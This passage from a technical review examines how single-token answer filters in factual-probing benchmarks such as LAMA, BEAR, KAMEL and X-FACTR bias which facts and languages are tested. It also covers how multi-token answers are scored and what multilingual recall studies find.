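Wiland and colleagues' own dataset, BEAR, also allows answers of any length, but it replaces the token filter with a popularity filter. Its main version has 7,731 facts in 60 relations and leaves out subjects and objects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. It can therefore include Buenos Aires but not an obscure village. BEAR is useful for studying the effect of answer length among familiar names, but researchers can learn little from it about most of the names that a one-token rule removes.

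### How different types of answer fare

Published counts cover only some types of answer. The table separates these counts from conclusions drawn from how tokenizers work. The percentages in the "counted" column come from Wiland and colleagues.

| Type of answer | Likely result | Counted | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Mostly kept | BERT keeps 68% of names (cased) or 73% (uncased) | More than half of cased BERT's losses are names of several words |
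| Languages | Mostly kept | XLM-R keeps 69% of LAMA's official-language facts | Widely spoken languages usually have one-word names |
| Sports | Mostly kept | No count | "Tennis" is one common word, but "rugby league" is two |
| Capital cities | Mixed | XLM-R keeps 54% of LAMA's facts | Large capitals survive more often than small ones |
| Musical instruments | Mostly lost outside BERT | XLM-R keeps 41% of LAMA's facts | RoBERTa keeps at most 40% |
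| Companies and other organisations | Mixed | No count | Short brands and acronyms survive, such as Sony and FIFA |
| People | Nearly all lost | No count | A full name has at least two words |
| Titles of works | Mostly lost | No count | Most titles have several words |
| Villages and small towns | Mostly lost | No count | Their names are too rare to have their own tokens |
| Dates | Bare years at best | No count | A full date needs several tokens |
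| Quantities | Small whole numbers kept | No count | Large numbers, decimals and units add tokens |

The inference is safest for people and full dates, which consist of several words or numbers. It is least safe for organisations, because whether the filter drops them depends heavily on whether the dataset uses the short name or the official one. Wikidata often stores both, so a researcher could keep some of these facts by accepting "FIFA" for the Fédération Internationale de Football Association.

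Whether a year passes the filter depends on the model. BERT has single tokens for many years, but Llama 2 and Qwen split every number into digits. A birth year that passes the filter for BERT will therefore fail it for the other two, even though they are newer and generally recall more facts.

### Why the kept names are frequent

Since tokenizers give frequent words their own tokens, a one-token rule directly selects for frequent words. Requiring the token to appear in several models' vocabularies makes the selection stricter. The five types of model used by Rakotonirina and colleagues share only 11,511 tokens, about half as many as the list used for LAMA. Kalo and Fichtel note that LAMA's answers are "very frequent words" and therefore often common entities, which are easier to predict.

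Whether a name gets its own token depends on how often the string appears, not how often the entity is mentioned. Square, the Japanese developer of *Final Fantasy VII*, has a name that is also an everyday English word, so a researcher who matches short and long names by string frequency would overestimate how much a model has read about the company. Lenovo is one of the largest computer makers in the world, but BERT has no token for it. In the experiments with WD-Known, a version of BERT trained further on such facts answered "Len" for Lenovo, "Xiao" for Xiaomi and "Wind" for Windhoek, the capital of Namibia.

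The filter also drops some familiar names, such as "United States" and "New York". Because these names are long as well, they are useful for separating the effect of length from that of frequency.

### Where LAMA's skewed answers come from

A few answers dominate many of LAMA's relations. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) found that French is the answer to 60% of the questions about native languages and Antarctica is the answer to 72% of those about continents.

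The token filter can cause this kind of skew. If a share *q* of a relation's facts have a particular one-token answer, and a share *p* of all its facts survive the filter, that answer's share becomes *q*/*p*. At the 53% retention rate in WD-Known, an answer's share would rise from 30% to 57%.

For continents, though, the filter had little to remove, because only North America and South America have two-word names. Antarctica's share before filtering was at least half unless those two made up more than 30% of the facts. KAMEL accepts both names, and Antarctica is still the answer to many of its continent questions.

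Wiland and colleagues blame random sampling instead. Wikidata has entries for many small islands near Antarctica, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, and a random sample is as likely to include any one of them as France. KAMEL has a similar case that is unrelated to tokens. Most of the animals with a recorded breed are racehorses, so the answer is nearly always "Thoroughbred".

WD-Known, which does not apply the filter, suggests the same for LAMA's relations in general. Its answers have an average entropy of 0.67, compared with 0.76 for LAMA, so they are somewhat less evenly spread. The comparison is rough because WD-Known also includes more obscure subjects and many more rare answers, but it gives no sign that the filter is the main cause of the unevenness.

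A stricter filter may still add some skew. Always giving a relation's most frequent answer is right for 22% of all LAMA's facts and for 26.9% of those that passed Rakotonirina and colleagues' five-way filter, though different ways of averaging might explain part of that increase. Filtering can also reduce skew within a single relation. If XLM-R does split "Antarctica" into several tokens, filtering for XLM-R would remove the most frequent answer in the continent relation.

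To see how much a model can guess without knowing the facts, Zhong and colleagues trained three models on other Wikidata facts: a simple classifier that used only the words in the subject's name, and two versions of BERT with all or some of their learned parameters replaced by random values. At least one of the three got 10,546 of LAMA's 34,039 facts right. Some of these were common answers, but the classifier also learned, for example, that a subject with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

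Pretrained models are also biased towards common answers. In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) hid the subject so that nothing in the prompt favoured one answer over another. The rank of the correct object still correlated at 0.26 with its rank when the subject was visible. The correlation was 0.43 with one kind of prompt tuned on training facts.

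Researchers can remove this skew by sampling equal numbers of facts for each answer, without changing how they treat tokens. WIKI-UNI, a rebalanced version of LAMA, does this, but seven of its 41 relations supply over half of its facts. BEAR balances the answers within each relation and the number of facts per relation.

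## Which languages the filter drops and what multilingual studies find

The losses counted so far are for English names. A one-token rule removes far more facts in many other languages, and nearly all of them in a few. A researcher who applies the rule when comparing languages may therefore be comparing different kinds of facts in each.

### Why names split more outside English

Tokenizers give whole tokens to frequent strings, so English words take up most of a vocabulary built mainly from English text. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) explains that words can break down into single bytes in scripts that the vocabulary barely covers.

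A single-token filter can drop names even in languages that use the Latin alphabet. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, give an example from multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Its vocabulary has "Hamburg" as one token, but its tokenizer splits the French spelling "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "bourg".

Non-Latin scripts have a further disadvantage with tokenizers that build tokens from bytes, as many recent ones do. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Bengali character three, so "Paris" is 5 bytes, Russian "Париж" is 10 and Bengali "প্যারিস" is 21. Byte-pair encoding has to join pieces 4 times to make one token of the English name, 9 times for the Russian and 20 times for the Bengali. The piece made by each join must be frequent enough to enter the vocabulary.

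Inflection further splits a word's frequency count among its forms. In Russian, "Париж" becomes "Париже" after "was born in", and whether each form gets its own vocabulary entry depends on that form's frequency. *X-FACTR* accepts only the form that fits the sentence. A researcher who checks the token count of the dictionary form may therefore be checking the wrong string, as happens in English when the leading space is left out.

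### X-FACTR's counts for 23 languages

*X-FACTR* has up to 1,000 facts for each of 46 relations, sampled so that common facts appear more often. Counting each fact once for every language in which it has names gives a total of 397,971. With multilingual BERT's tokenizer, 97,778 have one-token objects and 300,193 have longer ones. The table gives the counts for nine of the 23 languages.

| Language | Facts | One-token object | Multi-token object | Retention rate |
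|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilokano | 4,053 | 2,099 | 1,954 | 51.8% |
| Swahili | 6,834 | 2,840 | 3,994 | 41.6% |
| English | 45,684 | 18,903 | 26,781 | 41.4% |
| French | 40,240 | 13,886 | 26,354 | 34.5% |
| Yoruba | 4,609 | 930 | 3,679 | 20.2% |
| Russian | 26,265 | 3,391 | 22,874 | 12.9% |
| Greek | 13,034 | 742 | 12,292 | 5.7% |
| Chinese | 23,142 | 210 | 22,932 | 0.9% |
| Bengali | 9,383 | 53 | 9,330 | 0.6% |

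A language's script is a better guide to its share of one-token facts than the amount of text it has. The paper's appendix says that languages with a lot of text have a larger share, but its counts only partly support this. Ilokano, a language of the northern Philippines with very little text online, keeps a larger share than English, as do Tagalog and Swahili. All 14 languages in the Latin script keep at least 15% of their facts, while none of the nine others keeps more than 13%. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar split in ordinary text. Among languages with few speakers, those in the Latin script still need few tokens, while the others need many more.

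The likely reason is that small Latin-script languages benefit from the vocabulary of large ones. An Ilokano text may spell the name of a city or company as an English or Spanish text does, so the token already exists. Shared spelling helps less when a language adds its own marks to the letters, as Yoruba does to show tone. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba, despite its Latin script, fared worst of the tested languages with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

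Chinese does badly under the filter because multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits Chinese text into individual characters, so only a one-character name can pass. The usual Chinese name for France has two characters, and most names of people and cities have at least two.

*X-FACTR* also states that multi-token entities make up more than 75% of the facts in Wikidata, but in its English sample the share is 58.6%. Pooling all 23 languages gives 75.4%, so the statement probably describes the pooled sample. The pooled share depends heavily on the choice of languages, and is 63% for English, French, Dutch and Spanish together.

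The benchmark has no one-token rule, but it limits the length of an answer. The researchers tried every number of blanks up to a maximum and took the answer in which the model was most confident. The maximum was five tokens for English, French, Dutch and Spanish, which covers over 90% of names in those languages, and ten for the others, though a caption in the appendix also puts Vietnamese in the five-token group. A longer name can never count as correct, but the limit excludes far fewer facts than a one-token rule would.

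### Missing names and long names

A fact can also drop out of a multilingual dataset because its subject or object has no recorded name in the language. Kassner and colleagues built mLAMA by translating LAMA's 39,567 facts, using names from Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph. They could translate an average of 34% of the facts into each language. They kept the 53 languages in which they could translate more than 20%, and the average for those was 43%.

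Tokenization causes none of this loss, because mLAMA accepts translated answers of any length. It puts as many blanks in the sentence as the answer has tokens and averages the tokens' log probabilities.

In *X-FACTR*, a language with names for more facts could still lose more of them to a one-token rule. Chinese has names for about half as many facts as English, and the rule would keep less than 1% of them. Ilokano has names for only 9% as many facts as English, but the rule would keep half. That would leave Ilokano with 2,099 usable facts and Chinese with 210, although Chinese started with nearly six times as many.

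Adding more translated names would add few Chinese facts, and dropping the token rule would at most double the number of Ilokano facts. The losses can also interact, because entities with an Ilokano name are probably famous, and famous entities tend to have short names. Ilokano's high retention rate may therefore partly reflect which facts were available to count. Computing the rate for the same facts in every language would remove this effect.

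Kassner and colleagues use a similar control for accuracy, dividing a model's accuracy in each language by its English accuracy on the same facts. This keeps a language from looking better just because only the easiest facts have been translated into it.

Like CounterFact, mLAMA inherits LAMA's English filter. It can include Hamburg under its two-token French name, but it excludes facts whose object is Buenos Aires in every language.

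### Requiring one token in every language

Some comparisons require the same facts in every language. If every object must also be a single token in each language, the shared set can be no larger than the number of single-token facts in the language with the fewest. In *X-FACTR*'s sample, this leaves at most 210 facts if Chinese is included and at most 53 if Bengali is.

Among languages that use the Latin script, names spelled the same in every language, such as Madrid, Toronto or Sony, are the most likely to pass the filter as more languages are added. English, French, Dutch and Spanish all write "Madrid", so they need only one vocabulary entry for it. They need four for Germany, because they write "Germany", "Allemagne", "Duitsland" and "Alemania". Each added language increases the chance that one of the spellings has no token of its own. Few names share a spelling across scripts, apart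 from brands and acronyms that people often leave in Latin letters, such as IBM.

A filter that favours shared spellings would probably make a model's knowledge look more consistent across languages than it is. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tested how well a fact's frequency alone predicts whether OLMo recalls it. A frequency threshold was right for 72–84% of facts in the seven languages with non-Latin scripts, but for only 60–64% in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. In those four languages, the model recalled many facts that were rare in its training text. The study attributes this to knowledge transferring from English through shared words. If so, the filter would select the facts that transfer most easily.

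The shared spellings also complicate the frequency counts. A document that mentions France and Paris counts towards both the English and the French version of the fact, because both languages spell the names the same way. The study checked whether this changed its conclusions and found that it did not.

### What newer tokenizers change

*X-FACTR*'s counts come from a 2018 tokenizer, and many vocabularies are now larger and more multilingual. The newer measurements cover running text rather than names, so they only roughly indicate how many names would pass a filter today.

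The change is large for Chinese. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, reports that the tokenizer of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, uses 0.67 tokens per Chinese character, or about one and a half characters per token. Many two-character names could now be single tokens. Hindi tokenization has also improved, with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, averaging 9.3 bytes of Hindi per token, compared with 1.7 for GPT-2. Gubler warns against using these measures to compare languages, because a character or a word is not the same unit in every language. The measures are safest for comparing tokenizers on one language.

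To compare languages, other researchers tokenize translations of the same text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* found that Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In a study of either open model, a single-token filter would probably still drop most Bengali names. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages*, measured about 1.2 tokens per word for English and 3.1 for Greek and Maltese.

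Somide tested 11 tokenizers on African languages, and every one used more tokens per word for every language than for English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median was 1.88 times the English figure, while Amharic, which has its own script, reached 7.4 times. Gemma 4 had the best tokenizer for these languages, with an average of 2.38 times. Gemma's weights are public, so researchers studying a model's internals can choose one that splits these languages less.

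A low token count can also be misleading. Some tokenizers replace text they do not cover with a single "unknown" token. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) found that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts this way. This may also explain an odd result in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*: Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 19 times as many tokens as English with GPT-2's tokenizer, but less than half as many with multilingual BERT's. A filter that only counts tokens would accept a name replaced by one unknown token, even though the model cannot write that name. Researchers can catch this by decoding the token and comparing the result with the original name.

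### Studies that look inside multilingual models

Three studies have examined where and how multilingual models recall facts, and they handle long answers differently. They are *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) and *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Languages and models | Rule on answer length | Methods |
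|---|---|---|---|
| Fierro and colleagues | English and ten others; XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 | The full name must be correct, but effects are measured on its first token | Causal tracing, attention knockout, moving internal states between prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 languages on Llama 2, seven on BLOOM | Full answers for accuracy; the object's rank in the vocabulary inside the model | Reading each layer's prediction, comparing internal states across languages |
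| Lu and colleagues | English and five others; Llama-3.2-3B | The answer is expected as the next token; partial matches count for the English answer inside the model | Reading each layer's prediction, attention knockout, restoring and adding internal states |

Wang and colleagues don't use first-token scoring to measure accuracy because it can miss errors. When they asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, it answered South America instead of Antarctica. The Chinese names of both continents begin with the character for "south", so first-token scoring would have counted the answer as correct.

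### Which stages resemble English

All three studies found that models do much of their processing in a form that languages share. Wang and colleagues compared the internal states for the same fact in English and other languages and found that they were most alike in the middle layers, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The model first processed the relation, then the object, and only near the end turned the object into a word in the prompt's language. In Llama 2, this last step began around layer 28 of 32. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found shared circuits for equivalent questions in models trained on several mixes of languages.

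Lu and colleagues used attention knockout, which blocks attention from one position in the text to another in chosen layers. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject or relation hurt the model's predictions most in layers 10 to 20, in both English and non-English prompts. But some steps were weaker outside English. At layer 16, the word for the relation, such as "religion", was the model's top prediction for 43% of English prompts and 33% of non-English prompts.

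Fierro and colleagues ran causal tracing in each language. In EuroLLM and mT5, they could recover the answer by restoring the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token, as earlier work had found in English with GPT-2 XL. XGLM did not show this effect even in English, so the difference comes from the model rather than the language.

They also moved the internal state at the end of an English prompt into a prompt in another language that asked about the same relation for a different subject. For example, they might move the state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". When the second prompt was in Russian, EuroLLM gave the right object for that prompt's subject, but in English, for 64% of the pairs. The state evidently carried the relation and the output language, while the subject still came from the Russian text.

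### Whether answer length could explain the differences

Fierro and colleagues found the clearest difference between languages at the stage where the model produces the answer. In EuroLLM and XGLM, the answer's first token emerged mainly from attention layers for English prompts, but for most other languages feed-forward layers played a large part.

Answer length could explain this. The facts come from mParaRel, a translation of ParaRel, and ParaRel required every object to be a single token in English vocabularies. The English answers are therefore mostly short, while many of their translations probably have several tokens, so comparing English with Korean also means comparing short answers with long ones. The study's data could settle this, because it includes non-English answers of any length. EuroLLM gave 1,680 correct answers in Russian and 1,790 in Arabic, enough to compare short and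 long answers within each language. If feed-forward layers matter as much for one-token Russian answers as for longer ones, length is not the reason.

The results for the subject are less vulnerable to this problem because the model processes the subject before it selects the first token of the answer.

Other filters also affect these comparisons. XGLM and EuroLLM read from left to right, so the prompt has to end just before the object. That suits English but leaves fewer usable prompts in languages like Japanese, which usually put the verb last. Fierro and colleagues also kept only facts that the model answered correctly. For XGLM, this left 1,812 facts in English but only 13 in Hebrew, 7 in Persian and 6 in Japanese. They excluded these three languages and Korean from XGLM's results. Hebrew and Persian were not among XGLM's training languages, so answer length is unlikely to be the main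 reason for their low counts.

For most languages, the researchers kept only facts available in all of those languages, which removes differences in translation coverage. They also removed facts whose answer appears in the prompt, as in "Microsoft Outlook is developed by". This second filter matters in multilingual work because *X-FACTR* found that, of the facts multilingual BERT got right in at least one language, it got only 3% right in more than five, and in most of those the answer was part of the subject's name.

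Lu and colleagues have a similar problem with their correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B answered 46% of their test questions correctly in French and 36% in Spanish, but only 10% in Korean, 6% in Japanese and 2% in Chinese. French and Spanish therefore account for about four-fifths of the correct answers outside English, and an average over those answers mostly describes two closely related languages. The next-token rule may also lower some scores, because one of the ten relations is the university a person attended, and university names rarely fit in one token.

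The study traced 22% of the errors to the last step, in which the model had the right answer in English at layer 21 but gave a wrong answer in the prompt's language. In the other 78%, it did not have the English answer at that layer. This split depends on a loose matching rule, under which the model "had" the English answer if its top token appeared anywhere in the answer or contained it. "Budd" should count for Buddhism, but a single letter could count too.

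The share of prompts with a matching English answer jumped from 34% at layer 25 to 52% at layer 26, just when the model should be switching to the other language. This suggests that some of the matches in later layers may be stray fragments. A simple check would be to count a match only if the token begins the answer and is at least a few letters long.

There is good evidence, though, that answer length does not fully explain the failures. When Lu and colleagues gave the model the English answer and asked for a translation, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 21% when it had to recall the fact. Both tasks had the same expected answers, so the token counts were also the same. They then computed the average difference between the model's internal states in the two tasks and added it during recall. In cases where the model already had the right English answer, the share with a correct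 final answer rose from 40% to 68%.

Wang and colleagues also trace many errors to the last layers. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto". Tokenization may have contributed. The Chinese name for Ottawa begins with 渥, a rare character that a small, mostly English vocabulary may have to encode as bytes, while the name for Toronto begins with 多, one of the most common characters in Chinese. Researchers could study how often this happens by checking whether wrong answers tend to begin with more common tokens than the right ones.

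A strict one-token rule would hide much of this last step. Names that pass it in several languages are often spelled alike, so a model that has "Madrid" in its middle layers has nothing left to translate. Fierro and colleagues avoided this in part of their analysis by leaving out objects spelled the same in both languages, such as "Asia" in English and Spanish, because the output would not show which language the model was using.

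Newer studies of multilingual recall show that researchers can score a model's output without the single-token rule. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, let models write up to ten tokens and count an answer as correct if the output begins with the full name. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) samples 20 free answers to each question, translates them into English and compares how often each answer occurs in different languages. On a scale where 0 means that a model gives the same answers equally often in two languages, the average distance was 0.13 for capitals but 0.41 for occupations. A dataset mostly about capitals would therefore make these models look more consistent than one with many occupations, even with no limit on answer length.

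## How well models answer with one token and with several

In most published comparisons, models do worse on facts with longer objects, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers score a longer answer.

### Scoring an answer of several tokens

The most direct score is the probability of the whole name. Researchers usually compute its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. For BEAR, Wiland and colleagues write one sentence per candidate, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires", and check whether the true sentence has the highest summed log-probability.

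The full sentence is scored because accuracy fell when only the answer's tokens were scored, probably because some templates put the answer first. In "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", a left-to-right model predicts "Kampala" before processing the country, so the evidence of recall is in the probability it assigns to "Uganda".

BERT does not define a probability for a whole sentence, so Wiland and colleagues compute a substitute. They hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens. When they hide one piece of a word, they also hide the later pieces, because those would make the first one easier to guess.

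Kassner and colleagues instead use the mean log-probability per token, which can pick a different answer. Suppose a model has to choose the capital of Peru from two candidates, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Buenos Aires | 0.10 × 0.99 | −2.31 | −1.16 |

The sum ranks Lima first, since Lima has about twice the probability. The mean ranks Buenos Aires first because "Aires" is almost certain after "Buenos", which raises the average but isn't evidence about Peru. Wiland and colleagues found that the mean usually gave lower accuracy on BEAR, and they recommend the sum.

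The sum may have the opposite fault. *Cosine Similarity as Logits?* (Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) applied BEAR's scoring to 500 questions about word meanings, such as what kind of thing a deer is, with 948 candidates. The longer the correct answer was, the lower it tended to rank. The paper gives the correlation as 0.48 in its text and 0.61 in a figure. Its own method, DEER, compares the model's internal state at the end of the question with its state after a prompt that asks for a candidate's meaning in one word, instead of using token probabilities. DEER's rankings had no correlation with length.

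Jinno and colleagues conclude that the sum is biased against long names, but that follows only if questions with long answers are no harder than those with short ones. Longer names tend to be rarer, so some of the correlation may arise because those questions are harder. DEER also gives the model a description of each candidate, which probably helps most with rare names.

Ranking takes longer as the list of candidates grows. Jinno and colleagues estimate that BEAR's method would need about 330 days to run the smallest GPT-2 on all 93,003 questions in their source, with 40,943 candidates each. BEAR has at most 25 candidates for most relations and 60 for the rest. These short lists make guessing easier, and a random choice is right 4.7% of the time.

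In KAMEL, Kalo and Fichtel show the model up to ten solved examples of the same relation, then have it write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The answer must exactly match one of the object's recorded names. Some questions have several correct answers, so they report F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers. For a question with one correct answer and one prediction, F1 equals accuracy. Accepting alternative names raised the best model's score from 16.1% to 17.6%. The number of examples mattered more, since the same model scored only 10.9% with one example. Besides showing the format, the examples can reveal which answers are common.

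Sok and colleagues used a second language model to grade Llama-3.1 8B's answers to three sets of English trivia and search questions. The answers averaged 54.9% with this grader but 37.8% with exact matching, mostly because exact matching rejects correct answers that contain extra words. This 17-point difference from grading alone is as large as some of the gaps researchers have reported between short and long answers.

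### The gaps in BERT-type models

*X-FACTR* reported one of the first such gaps in 2020. With the simplest method of filling several blanks, multilingual BERT answered 22.40% of English facts with one-token objects correctly, but only 5.57% of those with longer objects. The Chinese scores were 9.61% and 2.22%.

That method fills all the blanks at once, predicting each one independently of the others. When asked for Barack Obama's profession, the model can produce "United of president". Better methods first fill the blank where the model is most confident, then use that prediction to fill the rest.

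| Method | English, one token | English, several | Chinese, one token | Chinese, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All blanks at once | 22.40% | 5.57% | 9.61% | 2.22% |
| Most confident blank first | 19.53% | 7.38% | 5.34% | 6.41% |
| The same, then revised from left to right | 19.48% | 7.57% | 4.63% | 6.67% |
| Best English method for long answers, with beam search | 9.29% | 11.06% | 2.38% | 6.30% |

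The best method for long English answers doubled their score but cut the score for one-token answers by more than half. *X-FACTR* keeps the model's most confident answer, whatever its length, so a method that is better at long answers also makes them more likely to be chosen. For the language Enrique Iglesias communicated in, the simple method gives "Spanish", while the best one gives "his own words". On the same facts, BERT scored 17 points higher on short answers with the simple method but 2 points higher on long answers with the best one. The 17-point gap is therefore poor evidence of how much less information BERT stored about longer names.

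Much of the model's difficulty came from having to guess the answer's length. When the researchers told it how many tokens the answer had, its accuracy rose by a relative 75% on average across languages, equivalent to a rise from 8% to 14%, but stayed below 20%. Accuracy on English one-token facts reached 25.5% under the same condition, so short answers kept an advantage even when the model was given the length. A left-to-right model doesn't have to choose a length in advance.

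Even when the prompt had the right number of blanks, many outputs were not plausible answers. In a sample of the English outputs, 22% repeated all or part of the subject and 18% were uninformative words such as "him". Only 17% named a wrong entity. An answer like "him" gives little evidence about whether the model has stored the fact.

In mLAMA, Kassner and colleagues prevented answers of the wrong type by making the model choose from the objects that occur with the relation. For example, multilingual BERT often answered with a year when asked where someone was born, which a list of cities rules out. With this restriction, the share of correct first choices for multi-token objects rose from 0.03 to 0.17, averaged over 53 languages. The model and the facts were the same in both cases, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference.

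However, the list also helps a model that has not stored the answer. It only has to pick the most plausible city, and in relations with few possible objects it will often be right by chance. The score of 0.17 therefore includes some lucky guesses, while 0.03 probably understates what the model had stored about these facts.

### The gap between LAMA and KAMEL

Kalo and Fichtel tested left-to-right models, which don't require guessing the answer's length. Their best model, OPT-13B from 2022, scored 52.90% on LAMA and 17.62% on KAMEL. Its KAMEL score rose to 23.99% when they used only 40 relations that both datasets contain. KAMEL's additional relations therefore account for about 6 points of the 35.3-point gap, and about 29 points remain when the relations are the same.

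Longer answers, rarer names and less predictable answers could all contribute to those 29 points. Always giving the most common answer from the training examples scores 9.7% on KAMEL, whereas Kalo and Fichtel cite 17.3% for a similar rule on LAMA. KAMEL cannot separate these causes, but its results for single relations suggest that answer length matters less than predictability. OPT-13B scored 77.7% when asked which group a minor planet belongs to, where the usual answer in Wikidata, "asteroid belt", takes at least two tokens. It scored 0% on people's years of birth, although its tokenizer stores many years as single tokens.

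BEAR also allows answers of any length, and OPT-13B scored 45.4% on it. This is much closer to the model's LAMA score than its KAMEL score is, even though BEAR balances its answers and removes subjects whose names reveal the answer. But BEAR uses familiar names and has the model choose from a list of answers. The comparison suggests that obscure names and the lack of a list explain much of KAMEL's difficulty, but not how much each contributes.

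### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model may answer a question about a rare name wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing facts from failed recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They gave each model the article text preceding the answer and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses were correct. They then removed the passage and asked about the same fact in two phrasings and in both directions, from subject to object and from object to subject.

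The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but still failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, models trained to reason recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

The gap between storing a fact and recalling it was larger for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and directly recalled 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most-viewed fifth, it had stored 99.5% and directly recalled 84.6% of those. Missing facts mattered much more in small models. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

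These percentages may be somewhat too high, because a passage of about 116 words can help a model infer an answer it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues limited this problem by choosing facts that are hard to guess. They compared facts by popularity, not by answer length. But if longer names are mostly rarer, missing knowledge is probably a large part of why an older model such as OPT-13B scores low on them in KAMEL, while failed recall is the more likely cause of low scores in a 2026 frontier model.

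### Giving the model the correct first token

Sok and colleagues used their first-token cue to test where in the answer recall fails. For an answer like Buenos Aires, they might start the model's response with "Buenos" and let the model continue. They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from three English benchmarks and from MKQA, a set of search questions that translators put into other languages. The study used seven of those languages. The main results leave out one-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer.

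The cue raised accuracy for every model on every benchmark and in every language. On the three English benchmarks, it corrected between 22% and 49% of a model's errors. The share was between 40% and 50% for 13 of the 16 models, and it barely changed with model size except among the smallest models. Llama-3.1 70B made 3,058 errors on 12,253 questions, and the cue corrected 47% of them. It also turned 4% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

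Several controls show that the token has to be the right one:

- A random token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average.
- The most probable wrong token among the model's own candidates lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models tested.
- A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed it by less than one point.

Accuracy also depends on the form of the cue. Giving Llama-3.1 8B only the first letter of the answer as a separate token lowered its accuracy by 7 to 13 points, even though the letter was correct. For example, its answer changed from "George Carlin" to "Gore Vidal", because the model does not normally begin "George" with a separate "G".

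### Whether the cue is only a hint

A correct first token also narrows down the answer. Someone who does not know where the 1900 Olympics took place could guess Paris after hearing that the name begins with P. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped the answers' first tokens, so that each token was right for one question and wrong for the other. They compared cases where the model gave the two tokens similar probabilities, and used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates.

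The models changed their answers about as often when given a wrong first token as when given the correct one, so following the token is not evidence of knowledge. But the four models tested were more confident in their continuation after the correct token for 60–67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected if the token were only a hint. This modest effect means that the models had some information about the correct answer that they did not use on their own.

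The models could also reach many of the same answers without a cue. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned step by step in 16 attempts per question, it answered correctly at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. One success in 16 is a generous standard, but it suggests that the model could recall many of these facts.

Finding the right start without help is much harder. Llama-3.1 8B completed an answer for each of 36 possible first characters. A correct answer was among the 36 for 64.2% of questions, but choosing by the model's own probabilities raised exact-match accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. The model usually still assigned a higher probability to the start it had originally preferred.

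### Differences between languages and tokenizers

The cue helped much less in languages with non-Latin scripts. The table gives the 16 models' average results on answers of at least two tokens, and its last column gives the average over the three tokenizers.

| Language | Accuracy without the cue | Gain from the cue | First tokens that are one character |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 28% | 22 points | 35% |
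| Spanish | 23% | 21 points | 37% |
| Russian | 19% | 8 points | 70% |
| Chinese | 18% | 12 points | 75% |
| Japanese | 17% | 12 points | 60% |
| Korean | 14% | 11 points | 83% |
| Arabic | 13% | 8 points | 50% |

The net gain equals about 31% of the errors in English but only about 9% in Russian and Arabic. A first token narrows down the answer less when it is a single character. One Russian or Arabic letter fits far more names than a Chinese character or Korean syllable does, which may be why Chinese and Korean gained more than Russian even though their first tokens are single characters more often.

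The tokenizer also matters within a single language. In Arabic, the cue added 16.8 points for Llama-3.1 8B but only 5.2 for Qwen-2.5 7B. Llama's tokenizer has the longest first tokens of the three in Arabic, averaging 2.0 characters compared with 1.7 for Qwen's. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the two models also differ in their training.

### How well the first token stands for the whole answer

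These results partly support first-token scoring. Giving Llama-3.1 8B only the first token of the answer corrected more errors than all longer cues combined, so most of the difficulty that cues can remove is in producing that token. But the model often failed even with the correct first token, and got 41% of the multi-token questions wrong in NQ-Open, a benchmark built from real Google searches.

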